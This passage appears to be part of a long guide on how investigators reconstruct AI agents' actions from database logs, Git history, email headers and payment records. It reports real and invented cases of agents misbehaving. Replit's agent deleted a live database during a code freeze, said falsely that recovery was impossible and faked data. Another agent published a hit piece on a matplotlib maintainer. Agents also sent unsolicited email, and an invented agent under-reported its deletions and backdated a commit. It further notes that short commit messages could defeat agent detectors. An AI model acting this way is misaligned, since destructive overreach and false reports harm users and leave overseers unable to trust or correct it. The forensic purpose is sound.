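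The reply reasonably challenges the traffic estimate. Cloudflare recognised the crawler across its network by a fingerprint, and a fingerprint of BrowserBase's browsers could match many BrowserBase customers. The reply is less convincing about the test sites, because few others had reason to visit them and Perplexity could report what they contained. Perplexity could also have fetched those pages through BrowserBase, which would make both Cloudflare and Perplexity partly right. Cloudflare could have linked the visits to Perplexity more firmly by showing each visitor a different code and checking which one appeared in Perplexity's answer.

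### Amazon's suit over Comet

Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California in November 2025 over Comet's use of Amazon's store (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). Amazon's main evidence of how Comet identified itself was the user agent. The complaint alleged that Comet falsely identified itself as Google Chrome and so "covertly poses as a human customer". Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves.

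Educated Guesswork replies that other Chromium-based browsers do much the same. Vivaldi mostly uses Chrome's user agent string, and Brave often does something similar, because some sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. This weakens the claim that Perplexity used the string to hide its agent, but it also confirms that the string is a poor way to tell Comet from Chrome.

On appeal, the two sides argued about who was accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's lawyer said that the agent would stop if somebody cut its connection to Perplexity, so the user could not be acting alone. Educated Guesswork counters that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the user's computer, and the agent would then keep working without that connection.

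The district court had granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court put it on hold in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The court vacated the injunction on August 4. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges considered the user, not Perplexity, to have accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, or a similar California law.

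Amazon asked the full court to rehear the appeal, but on September 10 the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continues in the lower court. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, writes that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic. That claim is broader than the ruling, which was preliminary and concerned two statutes.

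The court's ruling on access applies whether the customer or the agent clicked "buy". To find out which of them placed a particular order, an investigator would have to compare Amazon's log with Perplexity's. Comet's model runs on Perplexity's servers, so if the agent placed the order, Perplexity's log should show a model reply containing the instruction to click shortly before the purchase. A customer can place an order without such a reply.

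## Database transaction logs: what data changed

An order placed through Comet is stored as a row in a database, as is stall application 5512. Most databases record each change in a *transaction log* before making it in the table files. A *transaction* is a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all.

The log exists for crash recovery. Changing one row can mean rewriting several parts of a file, and a power failure halfway through could leave the file damaged. PostgreSQL's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* states that the database may change its data files only after it has saved log entries that describe the change. After a crash, the database uses the log to redo any changes missing from the data files. An agent with an ordinary account cannot skip the logging, so the log is close to complete. Postgres Pro, which sells its own version of PostgreSQL, names two exceptions: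 temporary tables and tables that a developer has marked as unlogged.

A statement audit log records the commands sent to the database rather than the resulting changes to the data. If an agent sends one command to delete every customer who has not logged in for two years, the statement log would have a single line with the text of the command. The transaction log would have an entry for each deleted row, but not the command. An investigator can't tell from the command's text alone which customers met the condition when it ran.

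### What three systems keep

PostgreSQL and MySQL are widely used open-source databases. Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an AI agent, and it manages the database for each app. Its customers use *point-in-time recovery*, which returns a database to an earlier state, rather than the log itself.

| | PostgreSQL write-ahead log | MySQL row-based binary log | Replit point-in-time recovery |
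|---|---|---|---|
| Old values | Usually only the row's location | The whole row, by default | In a copy from before the change |
| New values | Yes, though updates may omit unchanged parts | The whole row, by default | In a copy from after the change |
| Order | Position in the log | Order of commit | Only by comparing different moments |
| Commit time | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Rolled-back changes | Present, without a commit | Normally absent | Absent |
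| Needed beforehand | Log archiving and a full backup | Binary logging in row format, with enough retention | Recovery left on, with a long enough window |

The lack of old values in PostgreSQL's log is the biggest problem after a deletion. An administrator can make PostgreSQL log whole deleted rows by setting wal_level to "logical" and the table's replica identity to "full", but this only affects later changes. PostgreSQL also leaves deleted rows in the table's files until a clean-up process called vacuum removes them, so a copy of the files made soon after the deletion may still contain them.

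How long transaction logs are kept varies widely. A busy PostgreSQL server may reuse its log files within hours unless somebody has set up archiving. MySQL keeps its binary logs for 30 days by default, though hosting companies may delete them much sooner. Replit keeps seven days of history for live databases by default and can restore them to any second in that period, but a customer can shorten the period to six hours or turn the history off.

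### Following a deletion of 1,204 rows

Suppose the clean-up script in the invented run also had access to a PostgreSQL database, and the agent reported afterwards that it had removed 172 inactive customers. The trace has a gap from 14:02 to 14:31. An investigator could check the report in five steps (the clocks agree in this example):

1. **Copy the logs.** The investigator copies the archived log files, the last full backup from before 14:02 and the server's settings, and computes a hash of each file.
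2. **Find the transaction.** A program called pg_waldump prints the log in readable form. According to PostgreSQL's *pg_waldump*, only the user who installed the server can run it, so customers of a managed database usually have to ask the provider. The investigator searches the gap for deletions and finds two transactions:

| Log position | Transaction | Entry | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/5A10F2C8 | 88120 | First of 172 deletions from customers | |
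| 0/5A1194E0 | 88120 | First of 1,032 deletions from orders | |
| 0/5A119518 | 88120 | First of 172 updates to region_totals | |
| 0/5A12D7A8 | 88120 | Commit | 14:09:51.302 |
| 0/5A12D7E8 | 88123 | First of 60 deletions from invoices | |
| 0/5A12E910 | 88123 | Abort | 14:09:58.117 |

3. **Decode it.** The real log identifies tables by number, so the investigator has to look up their names in the database's catalogue. Transaction 88120 deleted 1,204 rows (172 + 1,032) and committed. Transaction 88123 ended in an abort, so the database rolled it back and the 60 invoices are still there. Anyone who counted deletions without checking for a commit would have reported 1,264.
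4. **Restore separate copies.** Crunchy Data's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains the method: restore the full backup, then replay the saved log. The replay can stop at a chosen transaction, an option that Pigsty's *How PITR Works* recommends for excluding one known bad transaction. The investigator makes one copy that stops just before 88120 commits and another that stops just after. Both stay off the network, because scheduled jobs in a restored copy could otherwise send emails or charge cards.
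5. **Compare the copies.** The first copy contains 1,204 rows that are missing from the second. Comparing it with the live database instead would mix in every change made since 14:09.

The agent's figure of 172 customers was correct, but the deletion also removed their 1,032 orders. The database has a rule, called a *cascade*, that deletes a customer's orders along with the customer. Cascaded deletions look the same as any others in the log, so the investigator has to find the rule in the table definitions. The updates to region_totals came from a *trigger*, which is code that the database runs when a row changes. It ran once for each deleted customer, and the comparison shows that it changed nine rows in all.

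The first copy also contains the old values, which show that 41 of the 172 customers described as "inactive" had ordered by phone within the past year.

With MySQL, the investigator could read the deleted customers directly from the binary log but might miss the deleted orders. In many versions, the storage engine carries out cascading deletes itself, and the binary log doesn't record them. The log would then contain 172 deletions, which would appear to match the agent's report.

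### Why the log rarely names the agent

PostgreSQL's transaction log has no field for the user who made a change. MySQL's log records a connection number, which identifies the user only if another log shows who opened that connection.

Several people and programs may share a database account, just as they may share a cloud role. For example, the sample connection string in Replit's documentation logs in as neondb_owner no matter who uses it.

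Many apps also use a *connection pool*, a program that keeps a few database connections open and shares them among many clients. Replit offers one, PgBouncer, in a mode where each transaction can run on a different connection. The database then records the pool's address instead of the agent's, and the connection may have been open for hours before the agent used it. The pool's log can contain the client's address, so that log is also worth requesting.

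Other database records can help fill in the missing name:

| Record | Default in PostgreSQL | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement log | Off | Text of each command, with the time and session | Which rows the command affected |
| pgAudit, an add-on | Not installed | Reads, tables used and commands inside functions | Which rows the command affected |
| Application name | Whatever the client sends | A label, such as a run number | Proof that the label is true |
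| Connection log | Off | Account, address and start of each session | What the session did |

Suppose the statement log was on in the invented case. At 14:09:51, it records a command to delete customers whose last_login was more than two years old. The command came from the address of the agent's machine, under the application name cleanup.py. The last_login condition explains the 41 mistakes, because customers who order by phone never log in. The name and address make the clean-up script the likely source, though another job on that machine could have used the same name.

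The investigator has to match this command to transaction 88120 by time, session and table. PostgreSQL can print the transaction's number on each line of the statement log, but it logs a command before running it and assigns the number only when something changes, so the first command to change anything usually appears with the number 0.

### Reads and whole tables

Ordinary reads don't appear in either transaction log. If the agent had copied the whole customer list before deleting part of it, the entries for transaction 88120 would be the same. Investigators could find the copying only if someone had turned on pgAudit or full statement logging beforehand. PostgreSQL does log failed commands by default, so an agent's unsuccessful attempts may be easier to find than its successful ones.

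Dropping a table does not create a log entry for each row. PostgreSQL logs the removal of the table's file, and MySQL logs the command. A restored backup may then be the only way to find out what the table contained.

Prisma, which makes database tools, traces most data losses caused by agents to a handful of commands that change the structure of tables, including some that make the database match a description in the app's code. Prisma was promoting its own safeguards, but the pattern fits several known cases. Restoring a backup doesn't always work. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

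### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The app used the same database for development and live use, which Lemkin had not expected.

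Lemkin posted screenshots of the agent's explanation. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes a message in which the agent said it ran `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database "appeared empty". The agent later told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and there were no automatic backups.

Both statements about recovery were false. On July 19, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post reproduced in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described rollbacks as covering database changes, so he could have checked the agent's claim without any logs. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knew to challenge such statements (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*).

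Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the agent had deleted live data and called this "unacceptable". He said Replit had backups and was starting to separate development databases from live ones. Replit also planned a mode in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any. CPO Magazine reports that he promised a refund and a postmortem, but Replit does not appear to have published the postmortem.

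Nobody seems to have published a database log either. The only check against the database that anyone has described is the restore, which the public knows about through posts. *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that even the number of lost records came from the agent's own message. The agent is a poor source, since Lemkin said it had also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

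| Claim | Published evidence | Record that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Its messages, Lemkin's posts and Masad's confirmation | Transaction log and connection log |
| It ran npm run db:push | Its message in a screenshot | Agent trace, then a statement log for the resulting commands |
| It deleted 1,206 and 1,196+ records | Its own message | A count in a copy from just before |
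| Recovery was impossible | Its own messages | The restore, which Lemkin reported as successful |
| The restore brought back everything | No published comparison | A comparison with a copy from just before |

The agent said it ran the command because the database already appeared empty, so the command may not have deleted the data. An earlier step could have deleted it, the agent's query could have failed, or the agent could have made up the reason when Lemkin asked for one. The order of entries in the transaction log would show whether the rows disappeared before or after the command.

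The name db:push doesn't show what data changed, because each project defines what the command does. It may have called a tool like Drizzle, whose push command compares the app's description of its tables with the database, then writes and runs SQL to make the database match. Depending on the differences, this could delete whole tables or leave every row in place.

Some later accounts treated the agent's messages as records. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the AI's "own logs" confirmed the deletion was irreversible, but this claim matches what the agent had told Lemkin in the chat. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, still refers to permanent data loss.

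Better evidence may have been available for about a week. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) explains that Replit then ran its databases on Neon, a hosted version of PostgreSQL that typically kept up to seven days of changes. Neon could create a copy of the database as it was at an exact moment, without affecting the live one. By comparing copies from just before and after the command, Replit could have counted the lost rows and checked whether the database was already empty before the command ran.

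Rolling back in place was the sensible way to get the app working, but it put evidence at risk. The rollback replaced the live database and, according to documentation quoted by The Stack, also discarded the context of the conversation with the agent. An investigator should save the chat and open a separate copy of the database before anyone rolls back.

Replit's agent can no longer modify live databases directly, but it can still change the structure of a development database. When someone publishes the app, Replit applies those changes to the live database after the user approves them. If the user overlooks a warning and approves the deletion of a table, the live database's log would date the deletion to the time of publishing, perhaps days after the agent deleted the table in the development database.

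## Version-control history: what code changed and who pushed it

Drizzle's push command relies on a table description kept in a file in the app's code. Developers usually store such files in Git, a program that keeps successive versions of a project, so an investigator may find the edit that led to a deleted table. Coding agents also use Git, often through the same command line as a person.

### What a hash fixes

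Each saved version is a *commit*. It contains:

- a hash that stands for all the project's files at that point
- the hash of the previous commit, its *parent*
- the name, email address and date of the *author*, who wrote the change
- the same details for the *committer*, who saved it in this form
- a message describing the change

Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents. As in CloudTrail's chain of digest files, each commit includes the hash of the one before it, so altering an old commit changes the hash of every later one. An investigator who has saved the newest hash can detect any change to the history behind it.

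A commit's hash covers the names and dates recorded in it, but Git doesn't check that they are true. Git takes the name from a setting and the date from the computer's clock, and lets the user override both. An agent could save a commit as "Dana" with last Tuesday's date, and the commit's hash would still be valid.

A *branch* is a movable label that points to a commit. A *push* sends commits to a shared copy of the project, usually on a code host such as GitHub, and updates that copy's branch to include them. A *force push* can move the branch to a commit that doesn't descend from the old one, so the replaced commits disappear from the branch's history.

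### Commit history, reflog and host events

Git also keeps a *reflog* on each machine, a list of the commits that each branch has pointed to there. The code host keeps its own record of pushes and of *pull requests*, which are proposals to merge one branch into another.

| Record | What it adds | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commit history | Content, ancestry, stated names and dates | It could replace the host's branch if it has permission to force-push, but not other people's copies |
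| Local reflog | When branches moved on one machine | Yes, on any machine where it can write to the project folder |
| Host's push, pull-request and audit events | The account, the time of receipt and the hashes before and after | Normally not, though it may be able to edit pull-request text |

The reflog on the agent's machine is not outside the agent's control, but a colleague's reflog may be. Codemia's *How can I find out who force pushed in Git* recommends using the Git host's logs to identify who pushed, and warns against confusing that person with the commit's author. The agent could write commits that a developer pushes, or push commits that a developer wrote.

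GitHub's activity view links each push to an authenticated user, according to *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository*. Companies that run their own GitHub server can also see the IP address, protocol and Git client for each push in the server's push logs, as GitHub's *Viewing push logs* describes.

### Recovering overwritten work

Suppose an agent force-pushes over a colleague's work. Git eventually deletes commits that no branch or reflog entry points to, so the investigator should start soon:

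1. **Copy the project folders.** The copies should include the hidden .git folder, which holds the reflog, from the agent's machine and from any colleague's machine that had the branch.
2. **Find the hash from before the push.** On GitHub, anyone who can read the project can filter the activity view for force pushes. Before GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023) announced this feature, they had to contact support. If the branch had a pull request, the force push also appears in its timeline, with a link that compares the two versions (GitHub, *Force push timeline event*, 2018). jvt.me's *How to Undo a git push --force* (2021) explains how to find the hash in the local reflog instead.
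3. **Retrieve the old commit.** The investigator fetches it by its hash, or takes it from a colleague's copy, and creates a new branch there in a separate copy of the project. The branch stops Git from deleting the commit.
4. **Compare the two versions.** This should include a list of commits that only the old version contains, since a file could look the same in both.
5. **Save the host's event.** It holds the account, the time and both hashes, but GitHub's audit log drops it after seven days.

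When a force push removes a commit from a public project's history, the commit's hash may still be in GH Archive, a collection of GitHub's public events. Truffle Security's *How to scan force pushed commits for secrets* describes a tool that uses this archive to find passwords and keys in commits that developers thought they had removed. A force push is therefore a poor way for a person or an agent to hide a change on GitHub.

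### When the stated order is wrong

In the invented run, the clean-up script deleted 172 customers at 14:09:51, including 41 who had recently ordered by phone. Suppose the script is in a Git repository with these three commits (the clocks agree):

| Commit | Parent | Stated date | Change | Host received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a41c | 90be | 13:48 | Agent adds cleanup.py | 13:49:10 |
| 7e90 | c2d5 | 13:52 | Agent makes cleanup.py skip customers with recent phone orders | 14:24:20 |
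| c2d5 | a41c | 14:05 | Dana edits the instructions on the host's website | 14:05:30 |

The host received the safeguard more than 14 minutes after the deletion, although the stated dates suggest that it was in place ten minutes before the script started at 14:02:15 and then failed.

A commit can sit on a machine for hours before anyone pushes it, so the time the host received it is only the latest time the agent could have made it. The agent also can't have made it before its parent existed, because a commit contains its parent's hash. The host itself created c2d5, the parent of 7e90, at 14:05:30 and received 7e90 at 14:24:20, so the agent must have made 7e90 between those times, and its stated date of 13:52 is false.

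A false date can have an innocent cause. Developers often *rebase* their work, replaying it on top of newer commits, which keeps the original author date but normally sets a new committer date. If both dates on 7e90 are 13:52, a wrong clock or a date set by hand is more likely than a rebase.

The agent could still have edited the file before 14:02 and committed it later. The 41 deleted customers are the best evidence against this, since a working safeguard would have prevented the deletions.

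An investigator can order a longer history by assigning each commit to the first push that contained it, then using parent links to order the commits within each push. If two commits in the same push are on separate branches, these steps may not show which came first.

### Signs that an agent wrote a commit

Some agents have their own accounts on the code host, and others work through the account of the developer who started them. Many add a *trailer* to the commit message, a line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, used such signs to build AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five coding agents. The table combines their search rules with the account types listed in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026):

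| Agent | Account that opens the pull request | AIDev's original rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | The developer's | Branch name begins with codex/ |
| Devin | Its own | Devin's account |
| GitHub Copilot | Its own | Branch name begins with copilot/, plus Copilot's account |
| Cursor | The developer's | Branch name begins with cursor/ |
| Claude Code | The developer's | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" |

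An account that only the agent's maker controls is the best of these signs. Anyone can choose a branch name, so *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) never treats one as sufficient evidence. Anyone can also type a trailer by hand or turn off the automatic one. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text, and that the default for adding Copilot as a co-author in the code editor Visual Studio Code changed in three consecutive releases. An investigator who relies on the trailer should therefore check the settings and software version from the day of the commit.

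Searching for only one kind of sign can miss nearly all of an agent's work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in a collection of public code, but a search for Claude's own author address returned only 28,154 of them (3.3%). Most of the rest had a trailer, a labeled line at the end of the commit message. For Codex, the search of commits identified only 37 of the 84,704 projects that had pull requests from it. The paper attributes this to *squash merging*, in which the host combines a branch's commits into one new commit and can lose the agent's name. An investigator should therefore search both commits and pull requests.

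Developers can also sign commits with a private key. As with signed web requests, a valid signature proves only that the signer had the key. An agent on Dana's computer may be able to use Dana's signing key and saved GitHub login. The author, the signature and the push event would then all identify Dana, and the commit might have no trailer. The IP address in a push log could help only if the agent ran on another machine.

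### Recognising agents by their style

Researchers have tried to identify agents from how they write and change code. The current version of the AIDev dataset contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), but most studies of this kind use a smaller set from popular projects.

In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of five agents wrote a pull request. The training used 41 features of 33,580 pull requests, such as the length of the description and the number of files changed. The classifier had an F1 score of 97.2%, but it did much worse on Claude Code. It identified 57% of Claude Code's pull requests, and 82% of the pull requests it attributed to Claude Code were correctly labelled. Agents wrote all the pull requests in the test, so the study could not show whether the method would distinguish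 agents from people.

A second study, Ghaleb's *AgenTag* (2026), added 6,618 pull requests labelled as human and removed trailers, links to tools and agents' names before training. The classifier distinguished agents from people with an F1 score of 0.89 on equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. It scored 0.81 when it used only the pull request's text and was tested on unfamiliar projects. The code was much less useful than the descriptions and commit messages.

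*AgenTag* also found that Codex's commit messages were unusually short, correcting the first study's inference that Codex wrote detailed ones. The first study had made that inference because multi-line commit messages were its classifier's main sign of Codex. However, the classifier's importance scores did not show whether Codex wrote such messages more or less often than other agents, and the classifier had probably recognised Codex by the absence of long messages.

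The labels are a weakness in both studies. The only way to find Claude Code's pull requests for AIDev was to search for its trailer, so a classifier with access to the trailer is partly reproducing the label. Removing all such markers cut the F1 score for Claude Code from 0.72 to 0.45. At least 5% of the pull requests labeled "human" also contained an explicit sign of AI help.

Horikawa and colleagues tested individual commits, which is closer to what an investigator needs. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed the markers and tested detectors on projects left out of the training data. The best detectors had an AUC of 0.859, which means that they scored a random agent commit above a random human one about 86% of the time. (Guessing would give 0.5.)

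But agents wrote only 5.9% of the commits in the test, and at that rate the most precise detector's flags were correct 33% of the time. Out of 1,000 commits, 59 by agents, it would flag about 88, and about 29 of those flags would be correct. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because the test counted any commit without a recognised marker as human.

The detectors relied mainly on length. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. When the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same project and month, every detector's AUC for Claude Code fell to 0.60 or less. Telling an agent to write short messages might therefore defeat these methods. One detector trained without Claude Code data had an AUC of 0.524 on Claude Code's commits, barely better than guessing. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that scores can help people decide which commits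 to review first, but cannot replace a record of who wrote them.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, the GitHub account crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. According to Willison (2026), Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the pull request, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents. Nobody knew who operated the agent.

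Shambaugh had no access to the agent's trace, so he collected the account's public activity from GitHub, using a method a reader, Robert Lehmann, had shown him. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The hit piece appeared eight hours into that period. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

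The 59 hours are strong evidence that software was running the account, since one person could hardly have kept up that pace without sleep. They are weaker evidence about the post, because a person could easily have been awake for the first eight hours. They also don't show what the agent had been told to do, because GitHub received the agent's actions but not its operator's messages.

Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, which might have suggested the operator's time zone. He decided the plot was unreliable because the agent was often replying to other people, so the pattern probably reflected when users in the United States were active.

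The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment. In a statement that Shambaugh published in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*, the operator said they had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and had mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but between those two denials wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably left out a "not", but the question of the agent's autonomy depends on that word.

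Shambaugh then estimated the odds of three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of his evidence | Record that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval | 75% | Long posts in quick succession, with made-up facts and a style unlike the operator's | The full agent trace |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator could message the agent at any time, stayed anonymous and waited six days | The operator's messages |
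| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | No such attack had happened before, and people often posed as bots on Moltbook, a social network for agents | Model providers' logs |

These odds are his personal judgement, and much of the evidence for the first explanation comes from the operator. The operator showed control of the agent's blog by posting there, but that doesn't confirm the operator's account of what happened earlier.

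The operator may have made the attack likely even if nobody ordered it. The agent's personality file, SOUL.md, contained the line "Don't stand down" and an invitation for the agent to edit the file. The operator did not know when that line was added. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history, but the operator published only one version. If the operator had kept the file in Git and pushed each change to a code host, the push events could have shown whether the line was there before the attack, though not necessarily who wrote it. The model providers' logs might also contain earlier versions, since a harness often sends such a file with its prompts. But the operator had switched between models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

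## Email headers and payment records

After PocketOS lost its database, Jer Crane helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories and email confirmations, because other companies still had copies of both. An agent that writes to someone or spends money usually leaves records like these. The invented examples in this section follow the trader from the street market, whose agent emails a shop about a canopy for the stall and then buys one for $480.

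### Reading an email header

An email's *header* is the block of technical lines above its text, most of which mail programs hide. Each server that handles the message adds a Received line at the top, so the oldest one is at the bottom. Here is a shortened header from the agent's message to the shop:

| Header line | Content | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication-Results | mx.shop.example: SPF, DKIM and DMARC pass | The shop's mail provider |
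| Received | From out.mailhost.example by mx.shop.example, 16:02:11 | The shop's mail provider |
| DKIM-Signature | Domain trader.example; covers From, To, Subject, Date, Message-ID | The trader's mail provider |
| Received | From 203.0.113.80 by out.mailhost.example, 16:02:09 | The trader's mail provider |
| Received | From front-desk by relay.trader.example, 15:41:30 | Uncertain |
| Date | 15:41:02 | The sending program |
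| Message-ID | c7f1@trader.example | The sending program |
| From | orders@trader.example | The sending program |

The sending program wrote the bottom three lines and could have put anything in them. The Message-ID is still useful, because both mail providers normally log it and replies repeat it. The Date is 21 minutes before the trader's provider received the message. The message may have waited in a queue, the sending computer's clock may have been slow, or the program may have made up the time.

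The second-lowest Received line is better evidence of where the message came from than the lowest, because the trader's mail provider observed the address 203.0.113.80 and used its own clock. The lowest line lists a front-desk computer as the sender, at 15:41, but a program can add false Received lines before it hands a message over, so this line is no more reliable than the Date. If 203.0.113.80 belongs to the machine that runs the agent, the front-desk computer probably wasn't involved in sending the message.

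An investigator should read the Received lines from the bottom up to follow the message's route, but decide which ones to trust from the top down, because the shop's own provider wrote the top line. Each lower line is reliable only if the server that wrote it and all the servers that wrote the lines above it are reliable.

A header may not contain an IP address for the agent. Gmail leaves the browser's IP address out of messages written on its website, so a message from an agent that operates Gmail in a browser has much the same header as one from a person.

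### What a DKIM signature covers

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) lets a domain sign its outgoing mail:

1. The sending server computes a hash of the message's body.
2. It chooses which header lines to sign. These must include From.
3. It signs those lines and the body's hash with a private key, and adds the result as a DKIM-Signature line.
4. The recipient's server fetches the matching public key from the domain's DNS records, recomputes the hash and checks the signature.

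A pass means that a server with trader.example's key signed the listed lines and the body, and that nobody has changed them since. As with a commit hash, this doesn't show that the Date is true. The signature normally doesn't cover the Received lines. It also doesn't cover the address that servers use to deliver the message, so somebody could send the same signed message to other people without invalidating the signature. The trader's provider would also sign a message the same way whether the agent or the trader sent it.

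Of the other two checks, SPF tests whether the domain in the return address allows mail from the server that connected, and DMARC tests whether the domain in the From line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. A sender can add a false Authentication-Results line, so the investigator should rely only on the one added by the recipient's provider. As with signed web requests, the investigator should save the public key along with the original message, because a forwarded copy or a screenshot isn't enough to repeat the DKIM check.

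### Sent, accepted, delivered and opened

Mail providers for businesses usually offer a *message trace*, a log of what happened to each message. Its statuses are easy to confuse:

| Status | Usual evidence | What may have happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | A copy in the Sent folder, or an entry in the sender's trace | The address doesn't exist |
| Accepted | The recipient's server answered with code 250 | The server later returned, quarantined or discarded the message |
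| Delivered | The recipient's provider put the message in a mailbox | It went to the spam folder |
| Opened | A program loaded a hidden image in the message | The recipient's mail software loaded it automatically |

Many email-sending services report a message as "delivered" once the recipient's server accepts it. Usually only the recipient's provider can tell which folder it went to. A missing "opened" event is weak evidence that the message went unread, because many people's mail programs block the images used to track opens.

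### The email to Rob Pike

In December 2025, Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, received an unsolicited email thanking him for his work. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", and the address was at agentvillage.org. Pike posted the message online with a furious reply. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, worked back from it to the agent's records:

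1. The email's signature named AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage that gives AI agents computers and open-ended goals and publishes replays of what they do. The goal for Christmas Day was "Do random acts of kindness".
2. Willison opened that day's replay but couldn't easily find the email. His browser's developer tools showed that the page was loading what looked like full transcripts.
3. He used his own command-line tool, shot-scraper, to save everything the page loaded in one file.
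4. He had Claude Code search the data for Pike's name and extract the exact entries that led to the email.

The entries came from the agent's own progress reports on December 25:

| Time (UTC) | What the agent reported |
|---|---|
| 18:37:38 | It had found Pike's address and typed it into a new message |
| 18:39:29 | It had typed the subject |
| 18:42:26 | It had typed the body but not clicked Send, and the Sent folder held 58 messages |
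| 18:43:34 | It had clicked Send and seen a confirmation, and the Sent folder held 59 messages |

Pike's copy makes this reconstruction convincing. Its subject matches the one the agent reported, and the times are consistent. The agent saw 10:43 AM beside the message in Gmail, while Pike's screenshot shows 5:43 AM. Both are 18:43 UTC if the agent's account used US Pacific time and Pike's used eastern Australian summer time. Willison published no headers, but AI Village gives each agent a Google Workspace account, so with the Message-ID it could have searched its own mail logs for the message.

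The email could not have shown how the agent found Pike's address. The agent also reported that it had added ".patch" to the URL of one of Pike's commits on GitHub, which reveals the author's email address.

The progress reports contain at least one mistake. The agent called Christmas "Day 268", but the replay was under Day 265. The last report lists emails to the programmers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum. Van Rossum later complained, according to an AI Village summary quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, and his complaint supports the agent's claim to have emailed him. According to the same summary, the agents sent "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers".

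Some people blamed Anthropic for the email because the sender's display name matched its model's, but Anthropic had no part in running the experiment. The domain in the sender's address was a better guide to the operator than the display name.

An email marked "sent" may not have reached anyone. Over two weeks in an earlier case, AI Village's Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists, but they had invented most of the addresses, so counting the emails in their Sent folders would greatly overstate how many people they reached.

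After the complaints, AI Village told its agents not to send unsolicited email. Willison pointed out that an agent with free use of a computer could still register a webmail account elsewhere. Its messages would then be missing from the operator's message trace.

### One purchase from authorisation to dispute

A card payment creates new records over days or weeks. The *issuer* is the bank that provided the card, and the *processor* handles card payments for the shop. The trader's canopy cost $400, and its side panels cost $80:

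| Stage | Time | New record | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | November 12, 16:20:05 | Approval code for $480 | The issuer approved the payment and reserved the money |
| Capture | November 13, 09:12 | Capture of $480 | The shop asked for the money, here when it sent the goods |
| Settlement | November 16 | Entry on the trader's statement, payout to the shop | The banks moved the money |
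| Refund | November 20, 11:30 | New transaction for $80 | The shop refunded the side panels |
| Dispute | December 4 | Case for $400, with a reason code | The trader told the issuer that they had not approved the purchase |

The authorisation is closest in time to the agent's action. A bank statement may give only the settlement date, which here is four days later. If the shop never captures a payment, the reservation of funds lapses and the purchase may not appear on the statement. An investigator should therefore also ask the processor or issuer for authorisations, including declined ones.

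The shop's bank statement may not show $480 either, because processors often combine many payments into one payout and deduct their fees. A refund doesn't erase the original payment. The reason code in a dispute records what the cardholder told the bank, so it is a claim for the investigator to test.

### Retrying a $480 payment

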